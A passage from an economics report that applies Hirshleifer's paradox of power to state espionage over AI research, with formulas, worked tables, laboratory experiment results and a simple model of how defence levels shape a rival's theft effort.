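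| m | Incomes are equal up to a budget ratio of | The gap widens at ratios of | The trailing state does better than in peace above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | never | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | never | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | never | 7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | never (unchanged at 8) | 31 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 to 235 | 261 |

The last column rises much faster than the others. At m = 2, a trailing state whose rival has five times its budget narrows the gap but makes itself poorer by doing so. An absolute gain is therefore much easier to lose than a narrower gap, and a government that cares about its own level of technology should worry about decisiveness well before m reaches 3.

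Wittenberg proves that more decisive contests make both sides spend more on appropriation only while neither side has more than about 3.6 times the other's share. Past that point, the stronger side can spend less, because each unit of its advantage has more effect. This is why the leader's appropriation in the first table falls after m = 2 and its research rises.

Wittenberg shows that Hirshleifer's model always has exactly one equilibrium, even at high values of m. The pool shrinks as a side spends more, so each side's income rises to a single peak and then falls. In contests over a fixed prize, high values of m can leave no stable pair of efforts.

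In AI, m would be high if only the best-funded intrusion could get past a laboratory's defences, and low if one dissatisfied employee could do what a thousand hackers could not. According to Wittenberg, m depends partly on storage, because claims to wealth are less decisive where people cannot easily store or move it. Model weights are files that a thief can copy and move, which suggests a higher m than for know-how spread across a research team. But luck matters a great deal in espionage, which suggests a low m, so the widening gap is probably more relevant to armies than to spies.

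### Being poorer and being less productive

A state can trail because it has little to spend, or because it gets little out of what it spends. So far, a unit of research has added one unit of output on either side. Now let it add b₁ units for the leading state and b₂ for the trailing state. As long as neither budget runs out, Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the ratio of the two sides' appropriation as

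F₂/F₁ = (b₁/b₂)^(1/(m + 1))

and the ratio of their shares as

p₂/p₁ = (b₁/b₂)^(m/(m + 1))

Neither formula includes the budgets. The less productive side spends more on appropriation and takes the larger share. With m = 1, if the leader is twice as productive, the trailing state spends 1.41 times as much as the leader and gets 59% of the output. If the leader is four times as productive, the trailing state spends twice as much as the leader and gets two-thirds.

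When a state with b = ½ moves one unit of its budget from research to appropriation, total output falls by half a unit, whereas the same move by the leader reduces it by a whole unit. Both sides gain from appropriation in the same way, so the state with less productive research has a stronger incentive to appropriate.

The following table shows how the two kinds of trailing state differ, and adds a third that is poor but efficient. In each case, the leader has a budget of 100 and a productivity of 1, and m = 1.

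| Trailing state | Budget | Productivity | Its income in peace | Appropriation (leader, trailing) | Incomes (leader, trailing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50 | 1 | 50 | 37.5, 37.5 | 37.5, 37.5 |
| Inefficient | 100 | ½ | 50 | 43.9, 62.1 | 31.1, 43.9 |
| Poor but efficient | 50 | 2 | 100 | 41.4, 29.3 | 58.6, 41.4 |

The poor state and the inefficient state would both produce 50 in peace, so they would seem equally far behind to anyone who looked only at their results. In the conflict, the poor state draws level with the leader, while the inefficient state overtakes it but still ends with less than it would have had in peace. If the inefficient state were even worse at research, with a productivity of ¼, it would gain in absolute terms, with 41.7 in the conflict compared with 25 in peace. The leader would then have 20.8.

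The efficient state could match the leader's output in peace, but it gets less in the conflict because its research is too valuable to give up. Its effort share is still higher, at 59% against the leader's 41%. A poor state can therefore spend a larger share of its budget on taking than its rival does and still end up behind.

Skaperdas proved the result about productivity in 1992, and Skaperdas and Vaidya restate it as a comparative advantage in grabbing. They illustrate it with warriors and lords, who lived better than the peasants who produced the food. They stress that this is only a tendency, since someone who is paid more may also be better at producing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result holds for a broad class of contest functions, not just the ratio formula.

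A leader that improves its own research can therefore help the trailing state more than itself. If the leader faces the inefficient state in the table and makes its own research 20% more productive, its income rises from 31.1 to 33.3, about 7%. The trailing state's income rises from 43.9 to 51.7, about 18%, although it has done nothing. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work by Gonzalez in which a side may even refuse a better technology that is free, to avoid the disadvantage of being more productive. They mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but which did not come into general use until the eleventh, though there are surely other explanations for that delay.

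It is hard to believe that a country with worse researchers would end up with more AI than one with better researchers. That part of the result depends on the common pool, which lets the trailing state take most of what the leader makes. A state also gives up less when it moves people out of a research programme that isn't achieving much, and this holds whatever fraction of the leader's work it can take.

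In Wittenberg's solution, the more productive the trailing state is, the larger the leader's budget advantage can be before the trailing state stops doing research. At m = 1 and equal productivity, it stops when the leader has three times its budget. It stops at 1.9 times if it is half as productive as the leader, and at 4.8 times if it is twice as productive. Once it has stopped, a small improvement in its researchers' abilities has no effect, because they are not doing any research.

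A state that is short of chips has a small budget, R, and a state that has the chips but few people who know how to train large models has low productivity, b. Policies that hold a rival back can reduce either one, with different effects on theft. If two equal states have budgets of 100 and productivity of 1, each spends 50 on appropriation. If one of them loses half its budget, it cuts its appropriation to 37.5. If it instead loses half its productivity, say because its best researchers emigrate, it raises its appropriation to 62.1. Export controls on chips may reduce both budget and productivity, since researchers with fewer chips also get less done.

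### An advantage in taking

The leader can make up for its disadvantage if it is also better at appropriation. Wittenberg multiplies each side's effort by its skill, so that a unit of effort from a side twice as skilled counts for two. If f is the leader's skill divided by the trailing state's, and b is now b₁/b₂, the shares satisfy

p₁/p₂ = (f/b)^(m/(m + 1))

The shares depend only on the ratio of f to b, and they are equal when f equals b. If the leader is twice as productive as the inefficient state in the table and twice as skilled, it spends 37.5 on appropriation while the trailing state spends 75. The leader's greater skill makes the two efforts equally effective, so each side ends with 37.5. If the leader's advantage in skill is larger than its advantage in research, it gets more than half.

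The formula can also favour the trailing state. If the poor state, with its budget of 50, has twice the leader's skill and equal productivity, it gets 43.9 and the leader gets 31.1, the same incomes as when the trailing state was half as productive. But it spends only 31.1 on appropriation, down from 37.5 when the two were equally skilled, and puts the rest into research. Wittenberg's explanation is that a side that is better at making claims keeps more of what it produces, so producing is worth more to it. In this model, giving a state's intelligence service better tools would therefore lead the state to spend less on intelligence. This result depends partly on the assumption that the same effort serves for both theft and defence. A tool that helps only with break-ins would not protect the state's own laboratories.

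Skill at taking does not change the total waste as long as both sides do some research. At m = 1, the states lose half of what they could have produced whether the leader is better at taking, worse or equal, and skill determines only how they divide the rest.

Skill is probably not independent of wealth, though, because rich states can usually buy better equipment, train more people and keep them longer. According to the lecture notes, assuming that skill is independent comes close to assuming the paradox itself, because it allows a much poorer country to be much better at fighting. Beviá and Corchón find that a richer country with a large enough military advantage becomes the one with an incentive to attack, provided that the poorer country has enough to be worth taking and that much of the war effort can be recovered. Great inequality then protects the poorer country, because it has little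 to steal.

For AI, skill means things like an experienced intelligence service for the state trying to steal and good security engineering for the leader. AI models that find software flaws could raise skill on both sides, and if they raise it equally, f does not change. A leader that keeps its best models for its own defenders would raise f, and could then keep more of its research without spending more on guards.

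### Research that fits together, and dislike of risk

In the simple model, the size of a state's budget has no effect on its share until that budget runs out. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace this to the assumptions that the two sides' outputs simply add up and that neither side minds risk. Dropping either assumption gives the richer side a larger share than the poorer one. *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) likewise finds that a larger endowment raises a side's share of income, but that various improvements in its productivity lower it.

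Two research programmes are complementary if each makes the other more useful, as when laboratories in both countries build on each other's published methods. Hirshleifer's production formula represents this with an s above 1. With s = 2, m = 1 and budgets of 100 and 50, the leader spends 40.4 on appropriation and the trailing state spends 30.5. The leader gets 57% of the output and the trailing state 43%, a ratio of 1.3 to one. Incomes would have been equal under simple addition. The weak form of the paradox still holds because incomes are less unequal than budgets, but the strong form fails because it requires equal incomes.

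The trailing state limits its theft because its small research programme is the scarce ingredient, and cutting it further would greatly reduce the total from which the state takes its share. It also never spends its whole budget on theft in this version, because as its research approaches zero, the next unit becomes so productive that some research is always worth doing. This is closer to what trailing states do than the all-or-nothing behaviour of the simple model.

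Risk matters when the winner of the contest takes everything, instead of each side getting a share. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning output worth 75, and each values income by its square root, a common way of representing a dislike of risk. Each would then value the gamble the same as a certain income of 18.75, while an equal peaceful division would give each 37.5. Both would therefore prefer a wide range of settlements to fighting, even if fighting destroyed nothing.

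Garfinkel and Skaperdas note, however, that open conflict becomes more likely when the sides have different beliefs about the situation, and that they know of no formal study of risk aversion under several kinds of uncertainty at once. AI espionage involves a lot of uncertainty, and a trailing state that could not tolerate several years without progress would have some reason to prefer research with steady returns over theft with a small chance of a very large return.

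### When the difference in effort counts

Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, a side that makes no effort still keeps part of the prize. One might expect this to remove the paradox, but putting the formula into the production model gives equal incomes again, as long as the two sides are equally productive and neither runs out of budget. If the formula's decisiveness parameter k is greater than 1/R̄, each side spends

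F = R̄ − 1/k

and ends with an income of 1/k. With budgets of 100 and 50 and k = 0.02, each spends 25 and gets 50. If k is 0.01, neither spends anything, because the first unit of effort would cost more than it brings. The strong form therefore does not need the ratio formula. Both formulas give the two sides the same incentive to take from the same pool, and that is what makes their efforts equal.

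The income of 1/k shows a weakness of the difference formula. If both budgets doubled, to 200 and 100, each state would raise its appropriation from 25 to 100 and still end with 50. All the growth would go into taking and guarding. This happens because the formula gives a lead of 10 units the same effect whether the two states are large or small, which seems unlikely for espionage over long periods of growth.

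The results of the two formulas differ more when the prize is worth more to one side than to the other. Hirshleifer gives an example in which an outside prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k = 0.04. The side that values it more spends about 66, gets 93.3% of the prize, and is left with 307 after costs. The other side spends nothing, keeps a 6.7% share worth 6.7, and cannot do better by spending. Under the ratio formula, it is never an equilibrium for one side to spend nothing.

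The losing side in Hirshleifer's example gives up because it would gain less from winning than its rival would. It is not poor, so the example doesn't directly show the effect of a shortage of resources. But a shortage can lower the value of the prize. A trailing state without the chips to run a large model at scale gains less from stealing its weights than a state with plenty of chips would. When the two sides value the prize more equally, one or both may vary their effort unpredictably, so a security team could see long quiet periods and sudden bursts of activity from a rival whose aims had not changed.

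## What laboratory experiments found

How far the paradox holds depends on things that outsiders can rarely observe in real espionage, such as how much each side spends and how decisive the contest is. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the rules, pay participants according to the results and watch what they do. Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, argues for experiments because real-world data on effort, ability and the value of the prize are hard to get.

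### The direct test

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 sessions with 279 people. Paired participants each divided an endowment between production and appropriation, as the model's two sides do. Some had a new random partner every round, while others kept the same partner throughout.

The researchers compared participants' choices to the Nash equilibrium and to a cooperative outcome, in which the pair holds back on appropriation and earns more in total. The results "overwhelmingly supported" the Nash equilibrium.

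*Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) summarises two further results of that experiment. People produced less when the rules favoured appropriation more. Under some rules, the two members of a pair also ended up with incomes less unequal than their endowments, which is the weak form of the paradox. We should expect this only under some rules, because in the theory the gap can widen when the contest is decisive enough.

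This is good evidence that people respond to these incentives roughly as Hirshleifer thought. But participants could capture a partner's output only because the experimenters wrote the common pool and the contest success function into the rules. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether a state that matches its rival's spending on espionage would capture a similar share of its rival's AI research.

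### Learning to hold back

Play drifted somewhat from the equilibrium toward cooperation. Durham and colleagues found that the drift was larger among people who kept the same partner, and larger by the sixteenth round than over the whole session. When one member of a pair held back more than the theory predicted, the other tended to do so too. The researchers took this as a sign that people were learning to cooperate, although non-cooperative play still dominated.

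The paradox can still hold when both sides deviate from the model in this way. With budgets of 100 and 50 and m = 1, the model predicts that each side spends 37.5 on appropriation and ends with 37.5. If both spent only 30, each would get 45. If both spent 45, each would get 30. The two sides end with equal incomes in all three cases, so a prediction about relative position can hold even when both sides make the same error, but the trailing state's absolute income is much more sensitive to such errors.

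States face the same few rivals for decades, so the fixed pairs are probably the better analogy. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, also found that repeated interaction considerably reduced appropriation, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. To reach peace, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources.

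A trailing state would find that signal hard to copy. If it called off its spies, its rival would have trouble telling whether it had stopped spying or was hiding it better. The finding does suggest that some long-standing rivals would devote fewer resources to taking from each other than the one-off equilibrium predicts.

### Choosing to produce or to prey

Other experimenters have separated attack from defence, which Hirshleifer's model combines. Duffy and Kim describe an experiment by Carter and Anderton (2001) in which a defender first divided resources between production and defence. An attacker saw that choice and then divided resources between production and predation. When the experimenters made predation more effective relative to defence, the amount of predation changed as the theory predicted.

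Duffy and Kim put people in groups of ten and had each person choose to be a producer or a predator in each of 30 rounds. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, while predators spent all of theirs taking goods. The experimenters called the roles "Type A" and "Type B" so that participants would not react to the idea of stealing.

The experimenters set the rules so that predation was very effective. In equilibrium, seven of the ten would be predators, earning $0.60 a round, and the other three would be producers who spent 70% of their time on defence and earned $0.41. If all ten had produced and nobody had needed defence, each would have earned $6.

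In three sessions without any central authority, play usually came fairly close to this equilibrium. Over the last ten rounds, the number of predators averaged slightly more than seven, and producers spent about 56% of their time on defence. Defence fell short of the equilibrium level mostly because of one session, in which it averaged only 29%. Twice in that session, all ten people chose to be predators, so nobody produced or earned anything. Low defence had made predation look attractive, and too many people switched to it at once.

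Most people switched between producing and preying from round to round, generally choosing whichever would earn them the most given what they expected the others to do. Ten people who each responded sensibly to their own forecasts still did worse as a group than the equilibrium, which is a reason to be careful about treating a state as one player. A government's choice between research and espionage also results from many separate decisions, by an intelligence service, a research ministry and private laboratories that may not know each other's plans. An experiment on individuals can't show that these organisations together would act like the single planner in Hirshleifer's model.

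In three more sessions, an eleventh participant acted as an authority, setting the share of time that every producer had to spend on defence and announcing it before the others chose their roles. The authority was paid the same as a producer. In theory, the best choice was 80%, just enough to make predation a bad choice. Over the last ten rounds, authorities set an average of 79%, and an average of fewer than one of the ten players chose to be a predator. Producers could earn $1.20 a round, twice what predators got in the equilibrium without an authority.

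The people in charge took about ten rounds to learn this, and all three later tried lowering defence to 70%. They told the experimenters they had hoped everyone would keep producing, which would have raised earnings to $1.80. But by Duffy and Kim's formula, this cut was enough to make theft worthwhile again. A lone predator among nine producers would have made about $2.26 at 70% defence, but only about $0.93 at 80%, less than a producer.

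Everyone in these groups started with the same resources, so the experiment doesn't test whether poorer people prey more. It shows that the return on taking depends on how many others do it and how well the producers guard their work. A trailing state that planned its espionage around last year's defences could make the same mistake as the people who all turned predator at once.

### When one side is less skilled

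Fonseca studied contests in which one side was better at competing. Two people, each with 300 units of experimental money, bid for a prize of 200, and neither got their bid back. A computer decided the winner by drawing a coloured ball from a virtual bag. In the unequal version, each unit bid added seven balls for the more skilled player and three for the less skilled one. People kept their roles for 30 rounds and met a random opponent each time.

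When one player is more skilled, the theory predicts that both bid the same amount, about 42, which gives the more skilled player a 70% chance of winning. It predicts that equally skilled players each bid 50. The table below compares these predictions with results from the last ten rounds. Payoffs are the player's average expected winnings minus the bid.

| Player | Predicted bid | Observed bid | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff |
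|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled | 50 | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| More skilled | 42 | 62 | 98 | 74 |
| Less skilled | 42 | 61 | 18 | 3 |

The less skilled players bid almost exactly as much as their opponents, as predicted, but did not catch up. The prize was fixed, so they had no production to give up and no larger rival output to take from. In Hirshleifer's production model with m = 1 and equal productivity, a side with the same handicap would spend about 1.5 times as much as its rival and limit that rival to about 60% of the output. Fonseca compares his design to a research race without spillovers, in which neither competitor learns from the other's work, which is nearly the opposite of a contest over stolen technology.

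The averages also obscure how much the less skilled players differed from each other. Nearly a third of their bids were 20 or lower, while about 15% were above 140, compared with about 2% of the more skilled players' bids. Some disadvantaged players almost gave up, and others bid far more than made sense. A leading state should therefore be careful about predicting a particular rival's behaviour from an average.

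Fonseca considered whether people overbid because they dislike earning less than their opponent. He calculated that even an extreme dislike of falling behind could only double the equilibrium bid, to 100 between equals and 84 in the unequal contest. Many bids were higher, so wanting parity for its own sake may explain some of the extra spending, but not all of it.

In another version, the more skilled player bid first and the opponent saw the bid before replying. A bid of 86 should have made any reply unprofitable, but first movers bid 64 on average in the last ten rounds, little more than when both players bid at once. In about four out of ten cases, a fairly high opening bid led the opponent to bid nothing or nearly nothing. But other opponents replied with very large bids, which lowered both players' expected earnings.

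Moving first raised the more skilled player's expected payoff from 74 to 83, although the statistical evidence is weak. When the players were equally skilled, moving first made no difference. In Hirshleifer's model, by contrast, a leader gains nothing by committing first. Whether a leading state could deter thieves by announcing a large security budget therefore seems to depend on whether the prize is fixed or comes out of both sides' production.

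### Whether people fight too much or too little

Fonseca's participants spent more than the equilibrium amount, while those of Durham and colleagues tended to spend less. The option to produce may explain some of this difference, because appropriation then visibly leaves less to divide. But it can't explain all of it. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) let people choose between production and protection before they bargained over the result. If they failed to agree, the winner of the conflict took everything. Most people still put too much into protection, and many then compromised even when conflict would have paid them more.

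That combination resembles the behavior of states that build large intelligence services and then use them cautiously. In the experiment, preparing for a fight used up resources whether or not one followed, so we should not assume that real rivals would waste less than the model predicts just because they often avoid open conflict.

### How the size of the budget affects effort

In a simple contest over a fixed prize, giving people more money should not change what they bid, as long as they can already afford the equilibrium bid. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, tested this prediction with groups of three people who competed for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. Each person had a budget per round of 90 tokens in some groups, 180 in others and 540 in the rest, but the predicted bid was always 40. People kept whatever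 they didn't bid.

| Budget per person | Average bid | Bid as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.4 | 52% |
| 180 | 69.5 | 39% |
| 540 | 45.9 | 8% |

Bids rose by half when the budget doubled, then fell back when it tripled. The share of the budget that people bid fell with each increase, which looks a little like the paradox of power. But most of that decline is arithmetic, because a constant bid of 40 would also be a smaller share of a larger budget. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment does not test whether a poor player fights harder against a rich one. Baik and colleagues suggest testing unequal budgets next.

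A larger budget gives people more room to overbid by mistake, which could explain why bids rose but doesn't easily explain why they then fell. Baik and colleagues suspected that people with 540 tokens felt rich enough to care less about winning. To check, they gave other participants the middle budget of 180 tokens, plus a single payment of 360 that they could not bid. These people bid 46.6 on average, close to the group with 540 and well below the 69.5 bid by people with the same budget but no payment.

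This is fairly strong evidence that wealth made people less willing to fight. The reason is less certain. Baik and colleagues' explanation assumes that people dislike risk, but their measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict bids. They cite an analysis of 39 contest experiments by Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), which also found that overbidding was highest at intermediate budgets.

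In the group whose bids fell back, each person's budget was three times the value of the prize. Few governments probably value advanced AI at only a third of what they could spend on it. A trailing state is more likely to be in the lower range of budgets, where people with more to spend bid more. In Hirshleifer's production model, a trailing state that has not exhausted its budget also spends more on appropriation as that budget grows, but appropriation takes up a smaller share of it. A rival that is catching up may therefore steal more than before while devoting a smaller share of its resources to theft.

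## Copying technology compared with taking goods

Hirshleifer's model and the experiment that tested it both put everything the two sides produce into a common pool. AI research differs in two ways. A thief cannot take much of what a leading state produces, such as its data centres and the experience of its researchers. And a thief who steals an AI model or a method copies it, so the owner keeps the original. The paradox looks different in a model that allows for these facts.

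### When thieves can reach only part of the output

Let h be the fraction of each side's output that its rival can capture. Each side keeps the other 1 − h of what it produces whatever happens, and the two sides contest a smaller pool, h(E₁ + E₂). The leading state's income is then

(1 − h)E₁ + p₁h(E₁ + E₂)

Suppose that m = 1 and the leading state moves one more unit from research to appropriation. It gains a larger share of the smaller pool. It loses the secure part of that unit, 1 − h, and its own share of the rest, p₁h. It stops moving resources when

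(p₁p₂/F₁) × h(E₁ + E₂) = 1 − h + p₁h

The trailing state's condition is the same with the subscripts exchanged. If one side spent more on appropriation than the other, its next unit would bring it less and cost it more, so both sides could not be content. They therefore spend the same amount, as they did when everything was open to capture, and each gets half of the contested pool. Putting ½ for both shares gives

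F = hR̄/2

Income of a side with budget R = (1 − h)R + hR̄/2

With budgets of 100 and 50 and h = 0.2, each side spends 7.5 on appropriation. That leaves the leader 92.5 for research and the trailing state 42.5. The leader is certain to keep 74 of its output and the trailing state 34, and they split the contested 27 equally. The leader ends with 87.5 and the trailing state with 47.5.

| h | Appropriation by each side | Trailing state's effort share | Leader's income | Trailing state's income | Ratio of incomes |
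|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 75% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18.8 | 38% | 68.8 | 43.8 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 15% | 87.5 | 47.5 | 1.84 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 4% | 96.9 | 49.4 | 1.96 |

The trailing state's effort share is twice the leader's in every row, because both states spend the same amount and the trailing state has half the budget. The paradox therefore still holds for effort, but it mostly fails for results, because the absolute gap closes by exactly the fraction h. If a government's spies could reach only a fifth of its rival's work, the gap would close by only a fifth, and a government that expected parity from the original theorem would be badly disappointed.

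Skaperdas and Vaidya derive the same amount of appropriation from a model in which a share of total income is secure and two parties arm themselves to contest the rest. For states, they attribute that security to international law and agreements between governments. Such security takes a long time to build, and they think it is probably easier to destroy. Treaties do little to protect AI secrets, so h must depend mainly on how well laboratories guard their work and how much of it anyone could use elsewhere.

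Partial security also removes some of the model's stranger predictions. A trailing state whose rival has seven times its budget no longer has to give up research altogether. The share of its budget that it puts into appropriation is now h(1 + R₁/R₂)/4, which is a tenth when h = 0.05 and m = 1. The trailing state also now gains more from its own growth than from the leader's. At h = 0.2, an extra unit in its own budget is worth 0.85 to it and an extra unit in the leader's is worth 0.05, whereas the two were worth the same when everything was in the pool.

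An absolute gain also becomes easier to reach. At m = 1, the trailing state still does better than in peace only if the leader has more than three times its budget, whatever the value of h. But it no longer has to exhaust its own budget to gain, because it runs out of money only when the leader's budget is 4/h − 1 times its own, or 19 times at h = 0.2. With budgets of 100 and 10 at that value of h, each side spends 5.5 on appropriation. The leader ends with 85.5 and the trailing state with 13.5 instead of 10, a modest gain given that it put more than half of its budget into taking and guarding.

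So far we have treated h as fixed, but a laboratory can partly choose it. Caruso (2012), in *Differentials in Property Rights in a two sector-economy*, notes that most models of conflict put all production at risk, although real rivals usually have some income that nobody can take. Caruso lets each side divide its resources between guns, contested production ("butter") and secure production ("ice-cream"), which has diminishing returns. If fighting destroys nothing, each side keeps only half of any butter it adds. It therefore makes ice-cream until an extra unit of effort yields half as much ice-cream as it would butter.

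A leading AI laboratory might pursue worse ideas that depend on its own hardware or on a particular team, because its best ideas are easy to steal. Grossman, in *Inventors and Pirates*, counts this as a way of guarding ideas, along with locks, lawyers and encryption. The laboratory loses less to spies but forgoes its most valuable research. A low h can therefore be a sign that the threat of theft has already done harm.

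### What the owner of a copied technology loses

Technology is non-rival, which means one party can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Suppose a leading state has technology worth 100 and a trailing state has technology worth 50. If the trailing state could take a fifth of the leader's technology as it could take grain, the leader would fall to 80 and the trailing state would rise to 70, shrinking the gap from 50 to 10. If it copies that fifth instead, it still rises to 70, but the leader keeps 100 and the gap shrinks only to 30. Copying closes half as much of the gap as taking would, but it raises the two states' combined total from 150 to 170.

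When two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire in 552, China kept its silkworms but lost its monopoly (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, 2022). Similarly, the owner of a copied AI model can still use it and loses only the lead and the income that came from being ahead. That loss is very small for a government that wanted the model for its hospitals, but a government that was relying on military superiority may have lost most of what it paid for.

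Companies can lose a great deal of income when their technology is stolen. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms from 1995 to 2024. China benefited from 80% of them. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and its spending on research and development both fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms where the attempt failed had no similar decline. One was the paint company Valspar, whose technical director was arrested before he could hand over what he had downloaded. This is good evidence that the leak itself did the damage. But the thefts that become public are probably the more serious ones, so the typical theft may cost its victim less.

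Kao and Tadepalli found the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research. They think the key technologies in those industries are well established. AI laboratories replace their models within months, so they should lose less from each leaked secret, provided they can keep up that pace.

If technology behaved like a common pool, the thieves' side should have gained what the victims lost. Over ten years, American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40% and world exports in those sectors fell by 10%, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share. These estimates are less certain than those for firms, because Chinese exports also rose in sectors where espionage had failed. The beneficiaries may also have gained in ways that exports don't capture. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Meyersson and Glitz, 2017) found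 that East German spying narrowed productivity gaps with West Germany.

Some secrets are valuable only against a particular rival. Kao and Tadepalli describe a manager at the American company Orbit Irrigation who gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The theft didn't improve anyone's sprinklers, so it is close to Hirshleifer's case, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even though the thief took only a copy.

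Two states that steal technology from each other can both come out ahead. Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, found this possible because espionage transfers technology. For example, if two states each start with a budget of 75, spend 5 on spying, and copy work worth 20 that they did not already have, both end with 90. If each had instead taken 20 worth of grain from the other, both would have ended with 70, having lost the 5 they spent on spying. Whitney and Gaisford also found that the spying country typically gains even when its target runs counter-espionage operations, and that consumers generally benefit. They studied firms that compete to sell products, so their result applies better to commercial AI than to weapons.

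In Grossman's model, the rivalry is again over income. People choose to be inventors or pirates. An idea's total sales value stays the same however many pirates copy it, so each copy reduces the inventor's earnings. A single number, θ, measures how favourable conditions are for piracy. When everyone is equally talented, a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of people become pirates, and inventors spend the same fraction of their time guarding their ideas. At θ = 1, half the people are pirates and the other half spend half their time guarding, so the population as a whole creates only a quarter of what it could have.

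The result closest to the paradox of power appears when Grossman adds a few geniuses. If the geniuses are talented enough, they all invent and everyone else turns to piracy, since ordinary people give up little by not inventing. With one genius for every ten ordinary people and θ = 1, the geniuses would spend about 76% of their time guarding their ideas and keep about 24% of the ideas' value. As in the production model, being less productive pushes people towards taking. The geniuses guard so much because each pirate's gain is an inventor's loss. That is much less true of two governments that each want a capable model for their own use.

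### A model of one-sided theft

We can model the thief alone, without the common pool, to see what a trailing state would do when it can copy technology but not take goods. The numbers in this illustrative model are invented.

The trailing state has resources R and spends t of them on theft. The rest goes into its own research, which yields b per unit. The leader's defence is D, and k is the thief's skill. The chance that the theft succeeds is

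kt/(kt + D)

This is the contest success function with m = 1, except that only the thief chooses its effort. Success brings technology worth G on top of whatever the state has developed itself. Its expected total is

b(R − t) + G × kt/(kt + D)

In the common pool, part of the cost of neglected research fell on the rival. Here the thief bears all of it, at b for every unit it moves to theft. One more unit of theft raises the chance of success by kD/(kt + D)², so the best amount satisfies

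GkD/(kt + D)² = b

t = (√(kDG/b) − D)/k

With G = 100, D = 10 and k = b = 1, the state should spend about 21.6 on theft. It then has a 68% chance of success, an expected value taken of 68.4 and an expected net gain of 46.8.

The amount a state spends on theft, t, depends on the value of the target and the strength of its defences, which are the same for rich and poor thieves. The formula for t does not include the thief's own resources, R. A state with 100 spends 21.6 on theft, and so does a state with 50, for which it is 43% of the budget. A state with 20 would spend everything. So a poorer state again devotes a larger share of its resources to theft, this time without any common pool. But rich and poor thieves gain the same 46.8, as long as neither runs out of money, so theft does not narrow the gap between them.

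If the leader pulls ahead, raising G from 100 to 400, the trailing state's best spending on theft rises from 21.6 to 53.2. If the trailing state falls behind because its own budget shrinks, that amount doesn't change. As in the production model, the amount is higher when the state's research is poor. It is 34.7 at b = ½ and 12.4 at b = 2.

The assumption that research always yields b per unit matters a lot. Suppose instead that research is worth 20 times the square root of what the state spends on it. A state with 100 would then spend 19.9 (20%) on theft, a state with 50 would spend 14.4 (29%), and a state with 20 would spend 8.4 (42%). Poorer states still spend a larger share on theft, but a smaller amount. A state with less than 1 would not steal at all, because its first unit of research is worth more than its first unit of theft.

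Contests over a fixed prize usually get more wasteful as more contestants join. *Production Conflict Models* describes how their combined spending can exceed what the prize is worth. That need not happen when each contestant can take a copy. Ten states could each steal the same AI model without taking it from the others, although each might value it less once the other nine had it.

### Why stronger defences can bring more theft

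In the formula for t, defence appears twice with opposite signs. The table below holds G = 100 and k = b = 1 and assumes that the state has enough resources to carry out the theft.

| Defence (D) | Theft effort | Chance of success | Thief's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 68% | 46.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 50 | 20.7 | 29% | 8.6 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

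When defences are very weak, a little effort is nearly certain to succeed and more would add nothing. As defences improve, the thief has to work harder for the same prize, which is worthwhile until D reaches 25. Beyond that, the thief puts in less effort, and theft stops at D = 100, where the first unit of effort spent on stealing would gain no more than a unit spent on research.

*Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about policy. Stronger counterespionage can reduce foreign theft and increase domestic research, as governments intend, but it can also increase theft and reduce research. In the illustration, the only possible perverse effect is that the thief tries harder. The thief's chance of success still falls with every improvement in defence, so a leader that saw more attempts after tightening security would still be losing less.

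The number of attempted thefts is also a poor guide to how well a laboratory is defended. The thief spends 9 both when D is 1, where it nearly always succeeds, and when D is 81, where it nearly always fails.

The thief's skill (k) matters only relative to defence (D), so doubling k has the same effect as halving D. At D = 10, doubling the thief's skill cuts its effort from 21.6 to 17.4 because the job is easier. At D = 50, it raises the effort from 20.7 to 25 because targets that were hardly worth attacking become worthwhile. Better break-in tools could therefore lead to more attempts against well-guarded laboratories. In Hirshleifer's model, by contrast, greater skill reduced appropriation.

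Non-rivalry can also reduce how strongly the leader defends its technology. Suppose the technology is worth 100 to the thief, each unit of defence uses one unit of the leader's resources, and the leader sets its defence first, knowing how the thief will respond. If the leader would lose 100 from a successful theft, it should choose D = 25. If it keeps the original and loses only a lead worth 40, it should choose D = 4, and the thief will succeed 80% of the time. An owner that cares only about its own loss can therefore leave a technology poorly defended even when a rival wants it very much. This is a particular problem where the owner is a company and its government would lose more from the theft than the company would.

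### When stolen technology replaces the thief's own

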